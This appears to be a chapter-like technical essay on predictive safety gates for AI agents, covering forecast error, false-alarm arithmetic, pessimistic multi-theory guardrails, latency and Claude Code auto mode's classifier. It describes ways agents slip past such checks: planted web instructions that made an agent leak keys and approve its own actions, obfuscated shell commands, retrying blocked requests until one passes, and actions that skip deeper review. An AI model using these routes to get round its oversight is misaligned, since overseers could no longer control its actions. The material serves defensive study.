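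According to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods that learn from single steps can't generally do much better than an error that grows in proportion to the horizon. The paper argues that the much faster growth researchers often see comes from one-step errors larger than the theory allows. For instance, a learned model can predict a screen that the real system could never display. The model has no experience of what follows such a screen, so its next prediction may be wildly wrong.

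In the board game Diplomacy, a model's predictions several steps ahead are much less accurate when it doesn't know every player's orders. Ni and colleagues had models predict five steps ahead and scored how well the predicted units matched the real ones, with 100 as a perfect match. With every player's orders, their larger trained model scored 97.9 on the fifth step when it received the true board before each step, and 94.1 when it had to build on its own predictions. With only one player's orders, the score was 86.5 with the true boards and 55.4 without them.

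Checking every request limits modelling error, because each new forecast starts from the observed state. Errors build up within one forecast but don't carry over to the next. Janner and colleagues use a similar idea to train agents, replacing a few long simulations with many short ones that begin in states the agent has visited. Taken literally, their first bound for these short simulations implies that the model shouldn't be used at all. They justify simulating a few steps only after measuring how well the model predicts the results of new behaviour.

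Other methods vary the horizon with the situation. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) argue that no learned model is equally accurate everywhere, so they stop each simulation where the model becomes too uncertain. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that a successor to this method allows simulations of up to about 50 steps. One way to measure the uncertainty is to train several models and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ, the situation may be unlike the training data, but models with the same gaps in their training data can also make the same wrong prediction.

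A gate that stops its simulation early must still allow or block the request, whereas a training method that stops early only loses some practice data. The gate can treat the steps it did not simulate as dangerous, which causes more false blocks, or it can require a fallback that reaches a safe set before the forecast becomes unreliable.

### Searching a flawed model

Model errors do more damage when the gate searches many possible futures for a safe one or a dangerous one. Suppose a gate assumes the best case and allows an action if it can find a safe continuation. If no safe continuation exists, but the model wrongly rates each unsafe plan as safe 5% of the time, a gate that tries 100 plans has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that looks safe, assuming the errors are independent. A gate that assumes the worst case can wrongly block harmless actions. If it tries 100 harmless plans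 and the model wrongly rates each as dangerous 5% of the time, again independently, it will almost always block the action.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this model exploitation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may prefer plans that could never succeed in reality. Ni and colleagues measured the effect by having a Diplomacy player choose the best of several candidate actions using a model that was not given the other players' orders. As the number of candidates increased, the predicted gain grew, but the real gain hardly changed. An agent can produce the same effect by revising a blocked request until one version passes. Some versions that pass will be safer, but others will pass only because of the gate's errors.

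### What happened when researchers varied the amount of prediction

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how much agents gain from predictions. They compared three levels of involvement:

- *No prediction*: the agent acts under the environment's own permissions and restrictions.
- *Advice*: the agent may ask for a prediction about an action, and then does as it likes.
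- *Gate*: a predictor assesses every action that the rules mark for checking. If the predicted risk is too high, the gate blocks the action, and the agent has to propose another.

Like SafePred's, the predictions covered the next step and summarised risks that might arise later. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

One set of tests came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital work such as publishing a statement or filing a compliance report. Its safety score deducts penalties for breaking limits on tools, resources and the flow of information, and its completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks. Both run from 0 to 100:

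| Agent's model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

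The gate raised the safety score of all four agents. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points in safety and lost 4.66 in completion, while GLM-5.3-Flash gained 10.09 and lost 8.43. Advice raised the safety score of two agents and lowered it for the other two. When either of two other models made the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B, advice again lowered the agent's safety score, by about five or six points, and the gate raised it by about three or four.

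The paper's title fits the second benchmark better. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the available checks confirmed that it had done so safely:

| Agent's model | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% |
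| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% |

Here the gate helped one agent considerably, hurt another and made little difference to the other two. Excluding runs where the checks were inconclusive, GPT-5.6-Terra did slightly better with the gate (31.62%) than without it (29.44%).

Small differences in these tables mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for advice in the household tasks, so it received no predictions, yet it scored 5.5 points lower at that level than without prediction. The drop must come from chance or from the presence of an unused tool. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score on HarnessAudit also varied across three separate baselines without predictions, at 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40.

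Prediction also increased the number of tokens used (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), especially with the gate. On HarnessAudit, the average task took about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. In the household tasks, the averages were about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000.

The study doesn't include a gate that judges only the requested action, so the gains on HarnessAudit support having a gate but can't show whether looking ahead contributed to them.

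#### How well the models predicted risk

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked whether a particular action would break a safety rule. The action was either the requested one or a later one, up to the sixth step on HarnessAudit and the third in the household tasks. The models made some forecasts directly and others after writing out the intermediate steps.

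Several models found a much smaller share of the risky actions, and named the right rule less often, when they had to look past the requested action. Their overall accuracy could still stay fairly stable, because most actions were harmless and a model that rarely gives a warning is usually right about those. However, the model Qwen-AgentWorld declined comparatively little on HarnessAudit, and some models did better on the third household step than on the second. Writing out the intermediate steps didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B did this at the sixth step, with the full rules available, its accuracy improved but it found fewer of the risky actions.

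This test is stricter than a gate needs. Suppose a model predicts that an agent will leak a file at the third step, and the agent does it at the fourth. The scoring counts one false alarm and one missed risk, although the warning would have been worth heeding. A model also loses credit for predicting a real hazard that the recorded agent happened to avoid. The results show that models have trouble predicting which later action will break a rule, but a gate may only need to know whether any will.

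#### What happened when the predictions were wrong

Zhao and colleagues then altered the gate's feedback on HarnessAudit in four separate ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler, or garbled its key words. With unrelated text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.10 to 88.56, while its completion score fell from 82.41 to 71.92. They conclude that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted.

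But all four versions kept the predictor's judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still use the real forecast. The agent lost only the reasons for that judgement and could no longer tell what to change, which would explain why it finished less work. The result also didn't hold for every model. Without a meaningful explanation, Gemini-3.7-Flash scored lower on both safety and completion.

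A fifth version reversed the judgement itself, so that the gate blocked what the predictor considered safe and allowed what it considered dangerous. In a sixth, the gate didn't use a prediction at all. It ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result. The table gives the safety score followed by the completion score:

| Gate's feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
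|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| result from a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed gate achieved the highest safety scores because its agents did hardly anything. A safety score without a completion score is therefore no evidence for a gate. Blocking random actions as often as the normal gate did would have tested whether the forecasts themselves help. The reversed gate doesn't test this because it also blocked far more actions.

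Replacing the prediction with a real result made a large difference to the safety of Gemini-3.7-Flash and almost none to that of the other two agents. Violations remained even with real results. The gate checked later actions in the same way, so these violations probably came from actions it didn't have to check or from rules the available tests didn't cover, and better prediction wouldn't fix either problem.

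In one household run, an agent asked to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent asked to pour again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, partly because pouring was the point of the task. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. The strip was as dangerous as before, so the gate's error was about the requested action itself, not a distant consequence.

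### Rare harms and false blocks

Even a fairly good predictor gives mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions lead to harm, and a predictor catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of harmless actions. Of 10,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right. The predictor is correct in 94.85% of all cases, but a predictor that never raises an alarm would be correct in 99%.

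A long task multiplies the problem. If false alarms are independent, a harmless task of 50 steps meets at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To bring this below 10%, the predictor could raise a false alarm on at most about 0.2% of harmless actions. (Real false alarms often come in clusters, for instance whenever an agent opens a certain folder. Fewer tasks then meet one, but some tasks meet many.)

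Current guardrails have false-alarm rates far above 0.2%. On recorded web steps, the rate was 4.5% for SafePred and 2.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which judges only the requested action. At those rates, SafePred would interrupt 90% of harmless 50-step tasks and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would interrupt 72%, so gates that don't look ahead have this problem too. Looking further ahead makes the problem worse if the predictor catches fewer harmful actions. If it caught only 40% of them with the same false-alarm rate, about 7% of its alarms would be right.

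Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. In the example, the gate makes about six false blocks for each harm it prevents. If a block only makes the agent try another route, six false blocks are worth accepting to keep a customer database private. If the gate ends the run at the first alarm, it will stop 92% of harmless long tasks, and somebody will soon switch it off.

### Gates that allow for their own ignorance

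The methods so far use one model, or use several models as a warning. A gate can instead keep a list of theories about how the world works, each with a probability that reflects how well it fits the data. If the gate estimates an action's risk by averaging over the theories, weighted by their probabilities, it can underestimate the risk when the true theory predicts harm but has a low probability.

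Bengio and colleagues propose taking the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They call a theory plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The gate uses the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of the action |
|---|---|---|
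| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 2% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average is 5.4%, so a gate with a limit of 10% would allow the action. With α at 0.05, theory C counts as plausible because 0.08/0.98 is about 0.08, which is above α, while D doesn't because 0.02/1 is 0.02, which is below it. The estimate is then 30%, and the gate blocks the action. With α at 0.2, only A and B count as plausible, and the estimate falls to 2%. With α at 0.01, D counts as well, and the estimate rises to 90%.

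The method comes with a guarantee if the true theory is on the list and had a probability of *p* before any data arrived. The data come from the true theory, so they seldom count heavily against it, and the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × *p* is at most δ. So if α is smaller than δ × *p*, the true theory stays plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. As long as it is plausible, the highest predicted risk is at least as high as the true risk. This holds for every action and at every time, even if the agent's behaviour changes which data it collects.

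The gate can use a simpler rule if the data are independent samples from one unchanging source. It multiplies each theory's probability by the risk that theory predicts, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's risk. In the example, it picks C again. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true theory must predict at least as high a risk, because it is less probable.

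Both results require the true theory to be on the list, and the first can also require a very small α. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million and the designer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.00000005. A theory with a probability of one in ten million could then block an action.

#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried their rules on a bandit, a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and receives a random reward. Theirs had ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward was the number of features it had that were on a hidden list. The agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and learned from each reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the game ended. The agent favoured actions with high expected rewards, which conflicted with safety.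 Each game lasted at most 25 steps.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 games. Two each used one of the cautious rules, a third averaged over the theories, and a fourth was given the true list, which the others did not have. Each guardrail rejected any action whose estimated risk exceeded a limit, and the game ended if it rejected all ten actions.

The plausible-theory rule rejected almost everything when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the rule rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths. The simpler rule behaved like the plausible-theory rule with a low α. In this experiment, pessimism didn't clearly beat averaging, although only the pessimistic rule has the guarantee. The guarantee also applied to only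 a small range of α. With 1,024 equally likely lists, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005.

The experiment judges harm only at the next step. Actions in this game change what the agent knows, but not which actions are available or how dangerous they are, so the agent can't reach a dead end and looking further ahead would not help. The bound also allows other definitions of harm, such as a leak at any time in the next ten steps. Each theory would then have to predict those ten steps, including the agent's choices. Errors grow with the horizon, and the gate would use the highest of these forecasts, so it could become even more cautious.

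#### The objection that such a gate blocks too much

A theory can fit all the data and still predict disaster from a harmless action. For instance, it might predict that the first message to a new supplier will crash the mail system. If the gate gives this theory enough weight, it blocks the message. Nobody finds out that the theory is wrong, so the gate keeps blocking. More data don't help if they come only from actions that the gate allows.

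Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter. In the example with four theories, suppose a person takes the action and no harm follows. Under theory C, this outcome had a probability of only 70%, compared with 99% under A and 98% under B, so C becomes less probable relative to A and B. After two such demonstrations, C is no longer plausible at an α of 0.05. The estimated risk falls from 30% to 2%, and the gate lets the agent take the action.

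Demonstrations are weaker evidence against theories that predict only a small chance of a catastrophe. If a theory gives the action a 1% risk, each harmless demonstration reduces its weight by only 1% relative to a theory that predicts no risk. It takes about 230 demonstrations to reduce that relative weight to a tenth of its original value. The mentor also has to know that the action is harmless, and a person may be no better informed than the gate.

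Keeping several theories also helps when it is unclear what the gate's records mean. One theory may predict when harm happens, and another only when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. With a small enough α, the gate is likely to keep both. It can then block the first attempt to falsify the records, provided the theory that predicts actual harm counts falsification as harm.

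A neural network would have to estimate the theories' probabilities and find the pessimistic one, because exact calculation is feasible only in small games. The guarantee doesn't cover the network's mistakes, and an agent that has learned which requests get through may also have learned where those mistakes are.

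## Delay: what each check costs, and looking ahead only where it pays

A forecast takes time, and the agent usually has to wait for it. Suppose an agent has five possible actions at every step, and the gate uses a language model to predict what each action would do. Each call takes half a second, and the gate looks four steps ahead. The gate could predict every possible sequence, predict only the path the agent will probably take, or have the model estimate the risk of the next four steps directly.

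| Method | Calls per check | Time, one call after another | Shortest time with parallel calls | 50 checks, one call after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every sequence | 780 | 390 s | 2 s | 5 h 25 min |
| one predicted path | 4 | 2 s | 2 s | 100 s |
| direct judgement | 1 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 25 s |

The full tree needs 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 prediction calls. It also covers the four alternatives to the requested action, so the gate could suggest a safer one. Looking ahead from the requested action alone needs 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 calls, which still take 78 seconds. If every action has three possible outcomes and the gate predicts each one separately, the full tree grows to 54,240 calls.

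Adding computers reduces the delay only up to a point. The gate can make all five predictions for the first step at once, but it needs their results before it can predict the second. Four steps therefore take four rounds of half a second each, so a step-by-step forecast takes at least two seconds on any number of computers, unless each call gets faster. The gate also still has to make all 780 calls. The direct judgement avoids the rounds by skipping the intermediate states, but this means nobody can check the forecast step by step.

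### How long real checks take

Gates that apply fixed rules are fast. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which compares each tool call with a signed list of the agent's permissions and limits, such as a maximum payment. Across 1,000 decisions, the median time was 53 ms on the server, excluding network time. A local evaluation took 174 ms. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a gate for cloud infrastructure that checks each request against written policies and the true state of the system. It added a median of 12.4 ms.

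The developers of *DreamGuard* timed their own guardrail and several others on a machine with one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. They measured the time from when a guardrail received its input until it returned a decision. The table gives the range of averages over four benchmarks for these guardrails, and medians for the two rule-based gates:

| Gate | Type | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
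| He and Yu's gate | rules, no forecast | 12.4 ms |
| Open Agent Passport | rules, no forecast | 53 ms |
| DreamGuard | small trained network, predictive | 16–34 ms |
| TRACES | tracks risk over the run, predictive | 66–106 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | language model that classifies text | 130–446 ms |
| GuardAgent | language model that reasons in words, reactive | 5.3–7.0 s |
| SafePred | language model that reasons in words, predictive | 7.3–19.4 s |

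The figures come from different machines and tasks, so small differences mean little. But the slow gates are the ones that write out their reasoning, whether or not they look ahead. DreamGuard takes 25 ms on average to make a forecast, while GuardAgent takes several seconds to check the current action.

How much these times matter depends on how fast the agent works. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent from Microsoft Research whose recorded events typically came about five seconds apart. Its median successful task on one set of browsing tasks took 113.9 seconds, or roughly 23 events. If a gate checked every event, checks of 25 ms would add less than a second to the task, while SafePred's checks, which average about 10.6 seconds, would add about four minutes and make the task about three times as long.

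A blocked agent has to propose another action, which adds to the delay from the check itself. If a gate wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions and each retry takes five seconds, false blocks add an average of 0.25 seconds per action, ten times as long as a DreamGuard check. Sending 1% of actions to a person who needs a minute to answer adds another 0.6 seconds on average. Zhao and colleagues found that prediction-based gating raised token use to about 6.3 times the level without prediction on digital tasks and 3.2 times on household tasks, and retries account for part of that increase.

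### When a slow check is unsafe

The car from the section on dead ends is travelling at 10 m/s with an obstacle 14 m ahead, and needs 10 m to stop. If the gate takes half a second to reach a decision and the car keeps its speed meanwhile, the car will be 9 m from the obstacle when the answer arrives. Even a correct refusal then comes too late. For a check that takes *t* seconds, the car needs at least

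*vt* + *v*²/10

metres of clear road when the check begins. At 10 m/s, that is 15 m for a half-second check, 30 m for a two-second check and 110 m for a ten-second check. A longer forecast can therefore force the gate to keep larger margins, even if the forecast is perfect.

The gate could brake the car while the check runs. That is safe, but full braking stops this car within two seconds, so a two-second check would bring it to a standstill before every approval.

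In software, conditions can change between the check and the action. For instance, the backup that made it safe to overwrite a file may disappear during a ten-second check. The gate can lock the file and its backup until it decides, but this makes colleagues wait too. It can also record the version of everything it relied on, compare the versions just before the action runs, and repeat the check if anything has changed. On a busy system, this may force a slow check to start over many times.

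Delaying an action that would prevent harm can also do harm. If an agent finds a public link to customer records and asks to remove it, the records stay exposed until the gate approves the request. A designer can put such actions on a fast path, but only after considering who might depend on the link.

### Ways to make a check faster

If the designer computes the safe set beforehand, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for the water tank, the gate only has to do a quick lookup. But the designer needs a model that covers every relevant state, and has to repeat the analysis when the system changes.

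A trained predictor such as DreamGuard moves the work into training instead. It can handle situations that nobody listed, but its accuracy depends on how similar they are to the training data, and it doesn't provide the written explanation that a slower gate can. Its developers also list as a limitation that it doesn't propose a safe replacement for a blocked action, since an agent with no guidance may lose more time after a block.

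The gate can also check ahead while the agent is busy, as Könighofer and colleagues' shield does before a robot reaches a junction. A gate for an office agent could use the five seconds before the next request to assess the five most likely ones. If the agent requests one of them, the answer is ready; otherwise, the gate has wasted five checks and has to start again. With Hempel and colleagues' monitor, the agent doesn't have to wait for a check on any effect the monitor can hold back.

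A gate can also save time by reusing earlier assessments. In *AgentTrust*, if the language-model judge has already assessed the same material, the system returns the stored verdict. If the record has only grown, the judge reads mainly the new part. Otherwise, it assesses everything again. This saves a lot of reading in a long session, which may exceed 100,000 tokens. But a judge that reads only the new part can miss its connection with something old. A stored verdict can also become wrong when the world changes, so AgentTrust limits how long it keeps verdicts.

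### A cheap check for everything and a deeper one for some actions

Most of an agent's actions don't need a forecast, so a gate can run a quick check on every action and forecast only where a later check may come too late. Suppose the quick check takes 50 ms, a forecast takes ten seconds, and 5% of actions need one. The average delay per action is then 0.05 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.55 seconds. Over 50 actions, the agent waits 27.5 seconds on average, compared with more than eight minutes if the gate forecasts every time.

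The assumptions behind checking one action at a time suggest that the gate should look several steps ahead when an action can't be undone, such as sending a payment. They suggest the same for actions that commit the agent to further steps, start something the gate can't control, or weaken the gate's later checks, as changing permissions can.

Magentic-UI has a gate of this kind, called the action guard, built around irreversibility. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels:

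| Can the action be irreversible? | Example | What the guard does |
|---|---|---|
| never | scrolling a page | lets it run |
| maybe | clicking a button | asks a language model whether the user should approve it |
| always | uploading a file | asks the user |

Looking up a label takes almost no time, so the guard mainly delays clicks and other actions whose effect depends on the page. It doesn't forecast sequences of later actions. A designer who wanted selective lookahead could put a forecast where Magentic-UI has its language-model judge.

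Mozannar and colleagues tested the whole system on 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with instructions planted for the agent. None of the attacks worked with the default settings. When the researchers switched the protections off in an experimental version, planted instructions got the agent to send out private keys, and to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. That last attack breaks premise 5, that the gate still works. The tests show that the protections mattered, but not how much the action guard contributed, because the default version also asked users to approve plans, isolated the agent's programs and gave it a browser without the user's passwords.

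Twelve people also tried the system in one-hour sessions. Eight named delay as a problem, though they were referring to the agent and its interface as a whole. Six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it for payments. Adding to a cart is easy to undo, so a guard that requests approval for it draws the user's attention to the wrong step.

### The classifier in Claude Code

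Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, uses selective checks in a mode called auto mode. It replaces most of the questions that the agent would otherwise ask its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a requested action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately, as do actions that the user has specifically allowed.
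2. Edits inside the project's folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier based on a language model. This includes shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of further agents.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. The same model reconsiders the action, reasoning in words, only if that first answer is "block". Both stages receive the same text apart from the final instruction, so the system can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing of that text, which saves time without relying on an old verdict.

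The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps out instructions planted in web pages, but it also removes useful evidence. If an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

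Anthropic measured both stages on real and artificial actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-word answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The deeper check can remove a block from the first stage but can't add one, so it reduces false blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

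Looking further ahead wouldn't fix most of these misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The written rules provide some of the foresight. By default, the classifier must block an agent from switching off logging, scheduling its own jobs or changing its own permissions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess what the script does. When an agent delegates work to another, the classifier checks the assignment and later reviews what the second agent did. These rules cover many of the ways an action can escape or weaken the gate, without requiring a forecast for each request.

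A block normally goes back to the agent, which can look for a safer approach, so a false block usually adds one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline supports Chen and colleagues' warning about frequent interruptions.

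Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a list of what has changed. The miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This selective check of the present state doesn't require predicting what the agent will do next.

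### Dangerous actions that skip the deeper check

A deeper check can catch only what the quick check sends to it. If the quick check sends on 90% of dangerous actions and the deeper check catches 95% of those, the gate stops 85.5% of all dangerous actions. A perfect deeper check would raise this only to 90%.

besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of somebody else's experiment, gives an idea of how large this gap can be. The experiment put auto mode through 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action could affect. Of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, auto mode let 115 through (81.0%). Among the actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%, which implies 64 misses. The other 51 never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have stopped them. The scenarios were a stress test, and a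 language model assigned the labels with human verification, so the figures don't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

Auto mode assumes that editing a file inside a project is harmless, and it usually is. But if another program publishes the folder's contents every ten minutes, the edit soon takes effect outside the project. The mail archive from the section on dead ends poses the same problem. The new storage period is easy to reverse at first, so a quick check of reversibility alone would let the change through.

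Disguised wording can also get a command past a quick check. AgentTrust gives the example of a command that stores the name of the delete program in a variable and then calls it through the variable, so a rule that searches for the usual name finds nothing. The system rewrites such commands in plain form before applying its rules. It gave the right verdict on about 93% of disguised commands, but the rules had already been improved using the test scenarios.

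Listing the actions that may skip the deeper check is therefore safer than listing those that need it, because an unfamiliar action then gets the deeper check. The list has to be narrow. Many Claude Code users had rules that allowed every Python program to run, which would let almost any operation skip the classifier, so auto mode doesn't apply those rules.

A designer can also test the list without delaying anyone by running the deeper check afterwards on a random sample of the actions that skipped it. If the check finds no harmful actions in a sample of 3,000, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of all such actions are harmful, provided the check makes no mistakes. An agent that takes 10,000 of them could still take up to ten harmful ones each day if it takes that many daily.
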